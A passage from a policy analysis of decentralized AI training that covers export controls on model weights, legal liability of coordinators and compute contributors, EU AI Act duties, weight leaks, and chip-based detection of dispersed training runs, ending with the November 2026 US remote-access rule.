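It is less clear whether the rule covered the updates that nodes exchange. A node that has the previous weights can use an update to calculate the new ones, but the update itself is not a set of weights. If the rule did not cover updates, then without anyone sending it a controlled file, the Chinese node could have calculated each new set of weights until the run ended.

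Whether and when the organisers published the weights would matter even more. If they published every checkpoint during training, the weights would be public and so exempt. If they waited until the end, they could still invoke the exclusion in the Export Administration Regulations for fundamental research intended for publication. It applies only if the researchers have not accepted secrecy for commercial or security reasons, so an open project might qualify, but a network that wanted to sell access to its model would not. An open run could have escaped the US rule even with a known American company in charge and Chinese participants on a public list.

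The Chinese draft instead applies to technology leaving China, so it would not cover exchanges between the US and German nodes. The Chinese node sends updates abroad, and at this size they could count as core technology, especially if a Chinese organisation owned the model. But the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases and for joint research that uses resources abroad, which describes such a run quite well. A Chinese organiser that gave its name would probably get permission.

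If the American or German participant published the weights first, the weights would be in the public domain and the draft would no longer apply to them. In a data-parallel run, the Chinese control would therefore work only if the participants abroad, who already have complete copies, chose not to publish them.

| Run | 2025 US rule | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²² FLOP, published | outside, too small | outside, too small |
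| 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, published | outside, too small | outside, too small |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, published, organiser known | outside once public, and perhaps earlier as research | licence for the first release from China, probably automatic |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, kept private, organiser known | licence for transfers to China | licence for transfers out of China |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, kept private, participants unknown | licence required, but no identified exporter | licence required, but no identified exporter |

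Decentralization itself defeats the control only in the last row, where the run is permissionless, its nodes upload updates to shared storage as in Covenant-72B, and no organiser is known. Legally, each US node that sends controlled weights to China would be an exporter. But the nodes' owners might not know where the recipients are, and the government would see only blockchain addresses.

China's licensing procedure would fit such a run particularly badly. According to Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, a guide for Chinese technology companies, an exporter normally applies to the provincial commerce department before signing a contract and collects the licence after signing. In a permissionless run, the node that sends an update has no contract with the nodes that receive it, and the sender may never learn who they are. The interim registration system allows for exports without a contract, but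 it also relies on exporters to register.

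## Who could be held responsible for publication

A control on model weights has to apply to someone, and decentralized training runs so far have been less anonymous than a hypothetical run with no known organiser. In each of the three best-documented runs, a named company organised the training and decided what to release, though many of the people who supplied chips used pseudonyms.

### Roles in three runs

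A training run can involve up to eight kinds of participant: the coordinator, compute contributors, the publisher, the host, developers of the training software, funders, validators who check the contributors' work, and storage providers who hold updates or copies of the model during training. The table shows who filled these roles and gives the country of each company or institute where that country is well known.

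| Role | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B (Agora) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code author | Prime Intellect (US) | Covenant AI, with researchers from Mila (Canada) | Pluralis |
| Coordinator | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI, using the Bittensor blockchain | Pluralis |
| Compute contributors | 30, mostly under online handles, in five countries | at least 70, mostly known by cryptographic address | 176 operators, many unknown to Pluralis |
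| Validator | none | a validator on Bittensor that chose each round's updates | none for updates, but Pluralis checked nodes on entry |
| Storage provider | none, as nodes copied the model from one another | Cloudflare (US), in the contributors' own accounts | cloud storage that Pluralis managed |
| Publisher | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI | nobody for the weights; Pluralis for the code |
| Host | Hugging Face (US) | Hugging Face (US) | GitHub (US), for the code |
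| Funder | Prime Intellect, and contributors who donated chip time | Bittensor's token rewards | Pluralis, and contributors who supplied machines |

Every coordinator and publisher in the table is named, and 33 people signed the three technical reports. Lidin et al. list Covenant AI as their employer and Avraham et al. list Pluralis, but neither gives an address, so a government would first have to find out which country's courts could act against these companies. It would be easier to act against the US companies that store and host the files.

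Contributors who used pseudonyms might still be identified through company records. Jaghouar and colleagues connected all the INTELLECT-1 nodes through a private network from the company Tailscale, which normally registers each machine. Contributors to Covenant-72B uploaded their updates to their own Cloudflare storage accounts, so Cloudflare probably has contact or payment details for people whom Covenant AI knew only by an address. Pluralis kept a permanent record of contributor accounts and their machines, and its monitoring software logged when each node was present. A court could order any of these companies to hand over its records. The records might contain only an e-mail address or point to a cloud company in another country, but investigators could use them to begin tracing a contributor.

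### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

Covenant-72B relied on Bittensor to reward its contributors. If nobody controls Bittensor, a government cannot order anyone to cut off a run's rewards. A dispute in April 2026 provided some evidence about whether anyone controls it.

On 9 April, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre", as reported in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Changes to the network's software need signatures from a group of three people, an arrangement known as a multisig. According to Dare, the co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controls the group and makes changes whenever he likes. Dare also accused him of four actions against Covenant AI:

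- suspending emissions, the new tokens that the network pays out, to Covenant AI's subnets (projects with their own tasks and tokens),
- taking away the team's power to moderate its own discussion channels,
- withdrawing support for its subnet infrastructure, and
- selling large amounts of its tokens at moments of conflict to put it under pressure.

The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves replied the next day and denied having any power to suspend emissions. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because the subnets were not running, and that this affected their emissions as anyone else's sale would. The sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said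 he did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant. He did not respond to the claim that he controls the multisig.

Even by his own account, Steeves had considerable power over the project. He was one of its investors, he could reduce its income by selling tokens, and he could overrule its founder in its discussion channel. On the evening of the announcement, he wrote that Bittensor would introduce a new system of subnet ownership based on how long a team commits its tokens. This suggests that he expected to set the rules, although a social media post is weak evidence of how the network makes decisions. Dare's broader accusation remains unproven, but no one disputes that a three-person group approves upgrades.

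Covenant AI had a different kind of power, because the network also depended on it. The price of Bittensor's main token fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the company's announcement. Covenant AI could take its staff and methods elsewhere, and Steeves could not withdraw Covenant-72B because its weights were already public. But the company gave up the payment system that had attracted its contributors. Neither of The Block's two reports mentions the contributors having any say.

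A government that wanted to stop an unlawful run on Bittensor could order the company in charge to stop it, or press the three signatories to change the software so that the run earned nothing. The organisers could then move the run to another blockchain, as Covenant AI was free to do, but they would have to attract contributors again.

### Ooki DAO, Tornado Cash and Roman Storm

No court appears to have ruled on who is responsible for a decentralized training run. The closest cases concern financial software on blockchains, whose developers argued that nobody was in charge.

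In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organisation, is a group whose members vote with tokens on how to run a piece of software. Ooki's software let customers make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices, a service that requires registration in the United States. The company bZeroX had built and run the software, then transferred control to the DAO in 2021. The CFTC said the founders had hoped the transfer would put the software beyond the reach of regulators.

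The CFTC delivered its lawsuit through a help chat box on the DAO's website and a post on its online forum. In December 2022 William Orrick, a federal judge in California, accepted this as proper service. He held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people who pursue a common purpose without forming a company. Nobody appeared in its defence, and in June 2023 he entered a default judgment that imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered it to take down its website.

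The judgment has limits as a precedent because the defendant never argued its case and the judge did not decide whether individual token holders must pay. The CFTC had gone further in a parallel settlement with bZeroX's founders, who paid $250,000. There, the CFTC treated anyone who had voted with Ooki tokens as a member of the association and the founders as personally liable for its debts. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, objected that this penalised people for taking part in governance. In November 2024 another federal judge in California extended the idea to funders in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, allowing an investor's claim to proceed against three venture capital firms as alleged partners in a DAO. He did not decide whether they were liable.

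A federal appeal court took a different approach to Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that pools many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot match withdrawals to deposits. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), investigators had found that users laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024).

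The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that property is something people can own and exclude others from. Tornado Cash's core programs met neither condition, because in 2020 more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed everyone's ability to change or delete the programs. The court therefore held that the unchangeable programs were not property and that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. It left any gap in the law for Congress to fill. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it does not cover programs that somebody can still alter.

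The ruling did not protect the people who built Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted co-founder Roman Storm of conspiring to operate a money transmitting business that moved criminal proceeds. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York puts the amount at more than $1 billion (*Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*). Prosecutors concentrated on what the founders did control, such as the website through which most customers used the mixer. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the founders could also profit from Tornado Cash tokens. Critics saw the verdict as a threat to programmers in general. The Blockworks opinion article *Tornado Cash developer conviction raises alarm for open-source devs* argues that it treats code that never takes custody of customers' money as a money transmitting business.

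The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions, and prosecutors want to retry Storm on them. In August 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla set the retrial for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). At that time, she had not yet ruled on a motion to acquit him that she had heard in April 2026. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, says that Storm must also still be sentenced on the first charge, which carries up to five years in prison. As of December 2026, the case has produced a jury verdict but no appeal court decision that other judges would have to follow. A Dutch court has convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering.

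### Comparing software services with weights

Published weights resemble Tornado Cash's core programs in that the author can neither change nor withdraw them. If the US government tried to sanction a foreign model's published weights, users could make the same argument as the plaintiffs in *Van Loon*. But the comparison is imperfect, because a program on a blockchain runs on the whole network's computers and no single owner can remove it, whereas every copy of a set of weights is on a machine whose owner can delete it. Before publication, weights are even more like ordinary property, because a company can keep them private and sell access to them.

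The Ooki judgment would matter most for a network whose members decided together whether to release a model. A court could treat them as an association, even if it could notify them only through a chat box. In all three runs, however, a company made that decision. If Pluralis or a similar project gave its contributors voting tokens, the voters might face the risk that the CFTC wanted Ooki's voters to bear.

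The Storm case fits publication less well. Storm ran a service for years, and the jury convicted him on a charge that required proof that he knew the business was moving criminal money. Someone who publishes weights has no further role after the upload. The model then runs on other people's machines, and the publisher usually earns nothing from its use and does not know who uses it. It would therefore be hard to convict the publisher of a later crime, such as a cyberattack planned with the model.

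Under a control on published weights, which the United States has never had, the release itself would be the offence, so prosecutors would not have to prove any later misuse. They would also find it easier to show what the accused knew, because a coordinator chooses the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and can calculate with one multiplication whether a run will cross a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Civil penalties under US export law do not require knowledge, but criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

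### The provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns most duties for models to the provider. The provider is the person, company or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not users pay. Companies that only host the model file and contributors who only supply chips are not providers.

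Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a jointly developed model is usually the coordinator of the collaboration or consortium, though in some cases it may be the collaboration itself. This suggests that Prime Intellect is the provider of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant AI the provider of Covenant-72B. If a network had no coordinator, the Commission would have to treat the group as the provider. It would then face the difficulties the CFTC had with Ooki DAO, including deciding whom to notify and who should pay.

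The Act imposes these duties only on general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, a model that generates text generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than roughly 10²³ FLOP. Of the three runs, only Covenant-72B is above that threshold.

Providers of general-purpose models must

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
- give information to companies that build products on the model,
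- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and
- publish a summary of the training data.

The open-source exemption removes the duties to provide documentation and information. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights, the design and information on how to use the model. A qualifying provider outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative in the EU. Covenant AI's Apache licence meets the licensing condition, but the company would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. According to the guidelines, a provider that charges for access loses the exemption, so a network that sold access to its model, as Pluralis intends, would not qualify.

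The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 20 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, but only a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the US rule and the Chinese draft. In Europe, the full set of duties would apply to any decentralized run large enough to meet either of those thresholds, even if its organisers published the weights. One duty is to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. It is hard to see how a data-parallel run open to strangers could comply, since every participant would receive a complete copy of the model before training finished.

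The Act covers providers anywhere in the world if they place a model on the EU market, and offering a download that Europeans can use may be enough. But the model must be supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A company that publishes free weights to promote its business probably meets this condition, while a private person who posts a file anonymously may not.

Enforcement is harder abroad. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with no assets in Europe could refuse to pay, and if it publishes smaller models under a free licence, it has no representative there for officials to contact. The Commission can also request that a provider withdraw or recall a model. A provider can comply by switching off a model that customers use over the internet.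 If the weights have been downloaded, it can take down its own copy and ask others to do the same.

### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

Two leaks of models trained in data centres suggest how much a company can do once its weights are public. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to them on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a file through BitTorrent can also pass it on, so there was no central copy to delete. Some copies and download tools disappeared after Meta sent removal requests to sites including Hugging Face and GitHub, but other copies continued to circulate, and programmers soon adapted the models to run on laptops. Meta has not publicly identified the leaker. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama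 2, for anyone to download.

In January 2024 an account called "miqudev" uploaded Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model, to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only as a service. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. He said the leaked copy was quantised (compressed by rounding) and watermarked. Mistral had thus traced the leak at least as far as a customer, although Mensch did not name the person or say whether the watermark had helped. The company left the file online, and Mensch only suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

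The difference in tracing probably has much to do with how many people had the file, since Meta had given LLaMA to many researchers, while Mistral had a few early customers. A company can also make leaks traceable by giving each customer a slightly different copy. This would not work in a run like Covenant-72B, because all the nodes have to continue from the same weights after every exchange. A copy leaked at that point would be identical whoever leaked it, leaving at least 70 participants as suspects. Contributors to Pluralis-8B received only parts of the model, so a leak of the complete weights would point to Pluralis itself.

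Neither company recovered its model. Removing the file quickly would not have helped much. Stored at 16 bits per weight, Covenant-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes, which someone with a 200-megabit connection can download in just over an hour and a half. If a host removed it one day after release, hundreds of people could already have copies, and any of them could upload it again.

Punishing a publisher can still be worthwhile. A fine or prison sentence makes other companies less willing to release models illegally, and it can stop the publisher from improving or supporting the model. Once a court has found a release illegal, large cloud companies may refuse to run the model, so fewer people will use it. But none of this stops someone who already has the file and suitable hardware from using the model. For a model whose main danger is a single use, such as help with building a weapon, punishment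 would come too late.

Leaks also raise a question of fairness, because the leaker and the developer are different people. The employee who passed on Miqu decided to publish it, while Mistral trained it and chose who could have early access. Punishing only the leaker would give developers less reason to choose their customers carefully, while punishing only the developer could penalize a company for a theft it had tried to prevent. The coordinator of a permissionless data-parallel run gives up control over who gets access from the start, because anyone who joins can copy the weights. It would be reasonable to hold such a coordinator responsible for a leak that its design made likely.

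### Pursuing the contributors

When a government cannot find or reach a coordinator, it may turn to the people who supplied the chips. They did most of the physical work, and in a data-parallel run each of them had the weights. Deterring them could also be effective, because a run cannot continue without chips. Anyone who supplied Covenant-72B's expensive chips deliberately chose to take part and expected to be paid. US export law also forbids helping someone else violate it, and prosecutors might apply that rule to a contributor who knew what a run was for.

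At a hearing in the Storm case in April 2026, a prosecutor hinted at a similarly broad view, implying that anyone whose money had mixed with criminal funds in Tornado Cash might also be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. So far prosecutors have concentrated on the founders. Chainalysis, an analytics company that helped the government build its case, earned fees as a relayer in 2022, according to court documents mentioned by The Block. Relayers help users withdraw money from the mixer without revealing their addresses. Storm complains of a double standard because he was prosecuted and the company was not. Relayers are perhaps the closest equivalent to compute contributors, as they do paid work for a system that others designed.

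Contributors to a training run usually have little control over it. They do not choose the model's size, training text or release date. In Covenant-72B, the validator accepted an average of 16.9 updates per round, so even a node chosen every round did only about 6 percent of the work. Gauntlet, the scoring system, kept slightly more participants active than it needed and replaced anyone who dropped out. A contributor who left because of doubts would have changed almost nothing about the result.

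Contributors may also know little about the run. Someone who joins in the first week cannot be sure how long it will last or whether the total computation will pass a legal limit. Contributors generally don't know who else is taking part or which countries the other nodes are in. Many rent their machines, and the data centre operators who own the chips know even less. Punishing these contributors would hold them responsible for a decision they could neither predict nor prevent. It would also probably scare off participants in harmless research projects, and all the projects so far have been harmless.

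Two recent US decisions support a narrow approach, though neither concerns AI. In 2026, the Supreme Court found that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. Storm's lawyers have cited the ruling in his case, and a storage company or data centre could make a similar argument. In the same year, a federal judge acquitted two brothers of fraud after they took about $25 million by exploiting trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that she described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The brothers had violated other users' expectations, but in her view they had not lied to anyone. She limited her ruling to the evidence and charges at the trial.

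The Ethereum decision also affects what coordinators can demand. If a permissionless run has no terms of use, a contributor who publishes the weights early may not have broken any promise. Coordinators could reduce this problem by requiring contributors, before they receive the model, to accept written terms that ban publication without the necessary licence. Pseudonymous contributors could ignore these terms, but their acceptance would give a government evidence that they knew the rule.

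The case for pursuing contributors is strongest against those who did more than supply chips. Someone who uploads the finished weights is a publisher, and having also contributed 1 percent of the computation should not change that. A validator that selects the updates for every round has far more control than the nodes that submit them, because it can end the run by refusing all of them. An operator who runs a large share of the nodes also has far more control than an ordinary contributor.

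For everyone else, liability could begin with a warning. A contributor who keeps training after an official notice that a run is unlawful can no longer plead ignorance, and can easily stop. A government could deliver this notice without knowing contributors' names by publishing it on the blockchain where they look up the location of one another's updates, much as the CFTC used Ooki DAO's chat box. Contributors under the government's jurisdiction would then have to leave or break the law, while those in countries that allow the run could legally continue.

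## Chip controls and the detection of dispersed training

A government can warn contributors in order to take chips away from a training run that has already begun, or it can act earlier, when somebody buys or rents the chips. Unlike Covenant-72B's weights, which anyone who has them can copy almost for free, an H100 can't be copied. Only a few companies design chips of that class, and US export law applies to Nvidia's chips in whichever country they end up. A government that has lost control of a model's weights may therefore still influence who gets the hardware to train the next model.

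Chips also matter after a model is public, since serving a large model to many people takes costly hardware. But controlling chips gives a state little power over small models such as INTELLECT-1, which fits on a single gaming card if the user rounds the weights.

Export controls limit how many advanced chips a country or company can get, while monitoring data centres and their customers helps governments find large training runs. Dispersing a run can make it harder to notice but does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so most of the debate has been about detection.

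### Ball's argument and the reply

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (autumn 2024), the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued against relying on data centres. He already doubted that compute thresholds such as 10²⁶ FLOP would last. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more small companies. Raising it would miss capable models, because developers also learn to do more with less computation. Ball noted that models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release.

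Decentralized training also created an enforcement problem. The US Commerce Department had proposed that data centres check the identity of certain customers, as banks do, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required similar checks. To spare ordinary customers, the bill applied them only to those using enough computing power to train a model it covered. Ball objected that a developer could divide a training run among several data centres and stay below the limit at each.

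His objection is stronger against customer checks than against the thresholds. A developer that uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP passes a threshold of 10²⁶ no matter how many buildings it uses, so any duty to report the run still applies. But if the developer doesn't report it, no single data centre operator can tell how large the run is.

Ball did not know whether a training run could span data centres with different owners or mix different types of chip, and he thought a volunteer run on the scale of Folding@home was unlikely. INTELLECT-1 has since combined machines from different owners, and Pluralis-8B has mixed chip types, but both models are modest in size.

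In March 2025 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that fears about dispersed training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies, they said, own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even one spread over several sites, and a government can track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already record how heavily their customers use the machines and how much data they send. If they shared these records through a government programme, they could detect a customer who had split a training run among several providers. Heim and Pilz also thought it unlikely that anyone could build the sites in secret, since each would still be large and laying fibre-optic cables between them would require visible construction work.

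The ownership argument is the stronger part of this reply. It also applies to many community runs, because contributors who rent their machines leave records with the owners. The cable argument depends on how often the sites have to exchange data. Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged data once every 20 minutes through ordinary cloud storage and needed no new cables. Nobody has trained a frontier model this way, but the absence of construction work is weaker evidence than it seemed in early 2025. Transformer added that reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges between chips, might also remove the need for large sites.

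Heim and Pilz were also writing about the frontier training runs of the time. By the estimate given earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 0.2 percent of the world's AI chips for 100 days, and that share shrinks as the stock grows. More companies will therefore be able to supply a run of a fixed size, even if few can supply the largest runs.

### Detection, shutdown and the supply of chips

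In July 2025 Kryś and colleagues argued that dispersed training makes it harder for governments to detect a run and shut it down, but leaves the supply of chips as important as before.

The risk to detection is what they call compute structuring, which means dividing a training run to avoid a reporting limit, as people do with bank deposits. They think monitoring could reveal it, because the parts of a divided run have to communicate, but only if cloud companies share information. They judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. They were uncertain how likely anyone was to attempt structuring, and there is no known case among the runs of 2024 to 2026, whose organisers published their progress.

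The ability to shut down a training run matters to people who fear that a model might prove dangerous during training or after release. Kryś and colleagues describe a true peer-to-peer network, which is a goal of the start-ups rather than an existing system. If a node failed or left, the others would reorganise and admit replacements, and the run would continue. A government that closed one data centre would achieve very little. Covenant-72B, for example, did not meet this goal, because its validator could have ended the run.

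One argument for keeping export controls is that low-communication training changes how people can combine chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. The largest companies can adopt any improvement that volunteers make. A country or company with many chips therefore keeps its advantage.

The efficiency losses described earlier strengthen this argument. Separate nodes waste some of their work, so a chip shortage hurts a dispersed run more than a concentrated one. An organiser who disperses a run to avoid detection needs more of the chips that export controls make harder to get.

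Kryś and colleagues suggested that export controls should focus more on memory speed and on the equipment that connects chips within a node. Fast memory accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, which makes it hard for small participants to catch up. They wrote that governments may not need to intervene in decentralized training if it stays well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime.

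*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), a survey of technical measures, is more pessimistic about detection. It warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs if distributed training continues to scale. It also cites Ramiah and colleagues, who call the usefulness of restricting the equipment that links clusters "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the bandwidth. The proposal by Kryś and colleagues is compatible with this argument because it concerns connections inside a node, where chips still exchange data constantly.

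The survey presents the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller as the strongest sceptic. He argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. This is a good argument against supervising every computer that could join a training run, but a weaker one against controls on a narrow class of chips. Export licensing of H100s does not restrict laptops or ordinary servers, which contribute little to large training runs.

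### The remedies that MIRI proposes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, wants an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until it is safe. Such a halt would give some developers a reason to train in secret. Rahman (2026) estimates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that dispersed hardware could in principle support training on a scale that rules about large clusters would miss. The estimate extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, which is a serious caveat because the measurements by Charles and colleagues, for instance, covered no more than 8 nodes training separately.

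MIRI's draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states that registers and monitors every cluster of AI chips above a set size. The limit is the equivalent of 16 H100s, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary of Rahman's work. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by very fast connections or work together over any network. A dispersed run was therefore illegal under the draft from the start, but "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable," according to the summary. The proposed remedies are meant to make such a run easier to find.

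**Chip registries.** On the agreement's first day, governments would locate as many existing AI chips as they could and begin tracking them. They would need sales records from manufacturers, declarations from owners and a way to follow resales. The registry would cover much more than any current control. Each Covenant-72B node had at least eight B200s, which would have been enough to require registration by itself.

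No government is known to have created such a registry, and the closest measures are partial. The US rule of November 2026 requires suppliers to report monthly on certain shipments to US-owned recipients in five countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their graphics chip imports and power use.

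**Memory thresholds.** The original draft measured clusters by processing speed. After Rahman's study, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Memory limits the size of model that a data-parallel node can hold, however fast its chips are. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run, but this estimate comes from the same simulator and has the same weakness as the rest of the study. Governments could adopt the limit fairly easily because manufacturers publish the memory of each chip. The US rule of November 2026 still counts only processing performance.

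**Location verification** would help keep a registry accurate, although MIRI's summary does not include it. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the message has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The method requires a secure identity in each chip, trusted servers in many places and owners who keep their machines connected. It can show that a chip has left the country it was sold to, but not what the chip is computing or for whom. The November rule relies on customer records and does not require location verification.

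MIRI's agreement would offer rewards and legal protection to people who report a secret training run. A large dispersed operation would need many technicians to install and maintain its machines, and the organisers could not be sure that all would stay silent. Protection is most useful in countries whose courts would uphold it, and least useful where the government is responsible for the run. Existing law is narrower. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects only certain employees of frontier model developers who report catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover a technician who looks after rented servers.

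The United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and evidence at one site might lead inspectors to others. Such inspections would require states to admit foreign officials to data centres that may also hold commercial or military secrets. No agreement for such inspections is in force for AI chips.

Rahman adds forensic accounting, or tracing payments for chips and other expenses. This may be the most practical tool for a single government because tax and bank investigators already have the necessary powers.

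MIRI judges it "highly unlikely" that a dispersed operation could stay secret if all of MIRI's measures were in place. There is reason for some caution because MIRI advocates the agreement. More importantly, the judgement depends on cooperation between two governments that currently impose export controls on each other.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Since October 2023, the United States has barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China. Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in neighbouring countries grew to serve them, and how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.

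The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and also abolished the model-weight category 4E091. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain foreign companies.

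That amount is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. The TPP of a chip is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,832 TPP per chip). At the efficiency INTELLECT-1 achieved across three continents, that many chips could complete a training run of about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer per year without a licence.

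The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also covers a company in an unrestricted country that trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or supplies models to one.

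The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link between sites is enough. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the limit can therefore apply to a cloud service that spreads its work over several sites. For companies that operate many data centres, this closes much of the gap that Ball identified.

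Suppliers must collect evidence of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. If an operator begins to serve a restricted company above the threshold after the sale, that change counts as a new transfer and needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence.

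BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts systems used only to recommend products or content. The rule may still change, because BIS is accepting comments until mid-January 2027, and it may face a challenge in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access but has not become law. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already applied when a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

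### Whether the rule reaches small independent owners

The rule was designed for a Chinese company that rents a large block of chips from a few suppliers. A decentralized run differs in size and ownership, and often has no single customer. The table applies the TPP figures to actual runs and to a run at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, assuming 100 days and INTELLECT-1's efficiency.

| Run | Chips at one time | Aggregate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
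|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 112 H100s | 1.8 million | 15% |
| Covenant-72B | at least 160 B200s | at least 5.8 million | at least 48% |
| Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | about 33,000 H100s | about 520 million | about 44 times |

The rule would not have covered INTELLECT-1 even if all its chips had been in one building and used for a Chinese company. The same is true of Covenant-72B if its nodes were all the minimum size. A run large enough to concern those who wrote weight controls would be far above the limit if BIS counted all its nodes together.

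It is not clear that BIS could count the sites of a dispersed training run together. The nodes of a data-parallel run share a workload and hold identical weights, which seems to fit the definition of linked data centres. But the definition concerns facilities, and a community run links machines that different customers have rented. The data centres may have no relationship, and their operators may not know of one another. If BIS counted each site separately, most would be far below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise the method of aggregation in their comments to BIS, so the final version may be clearer.

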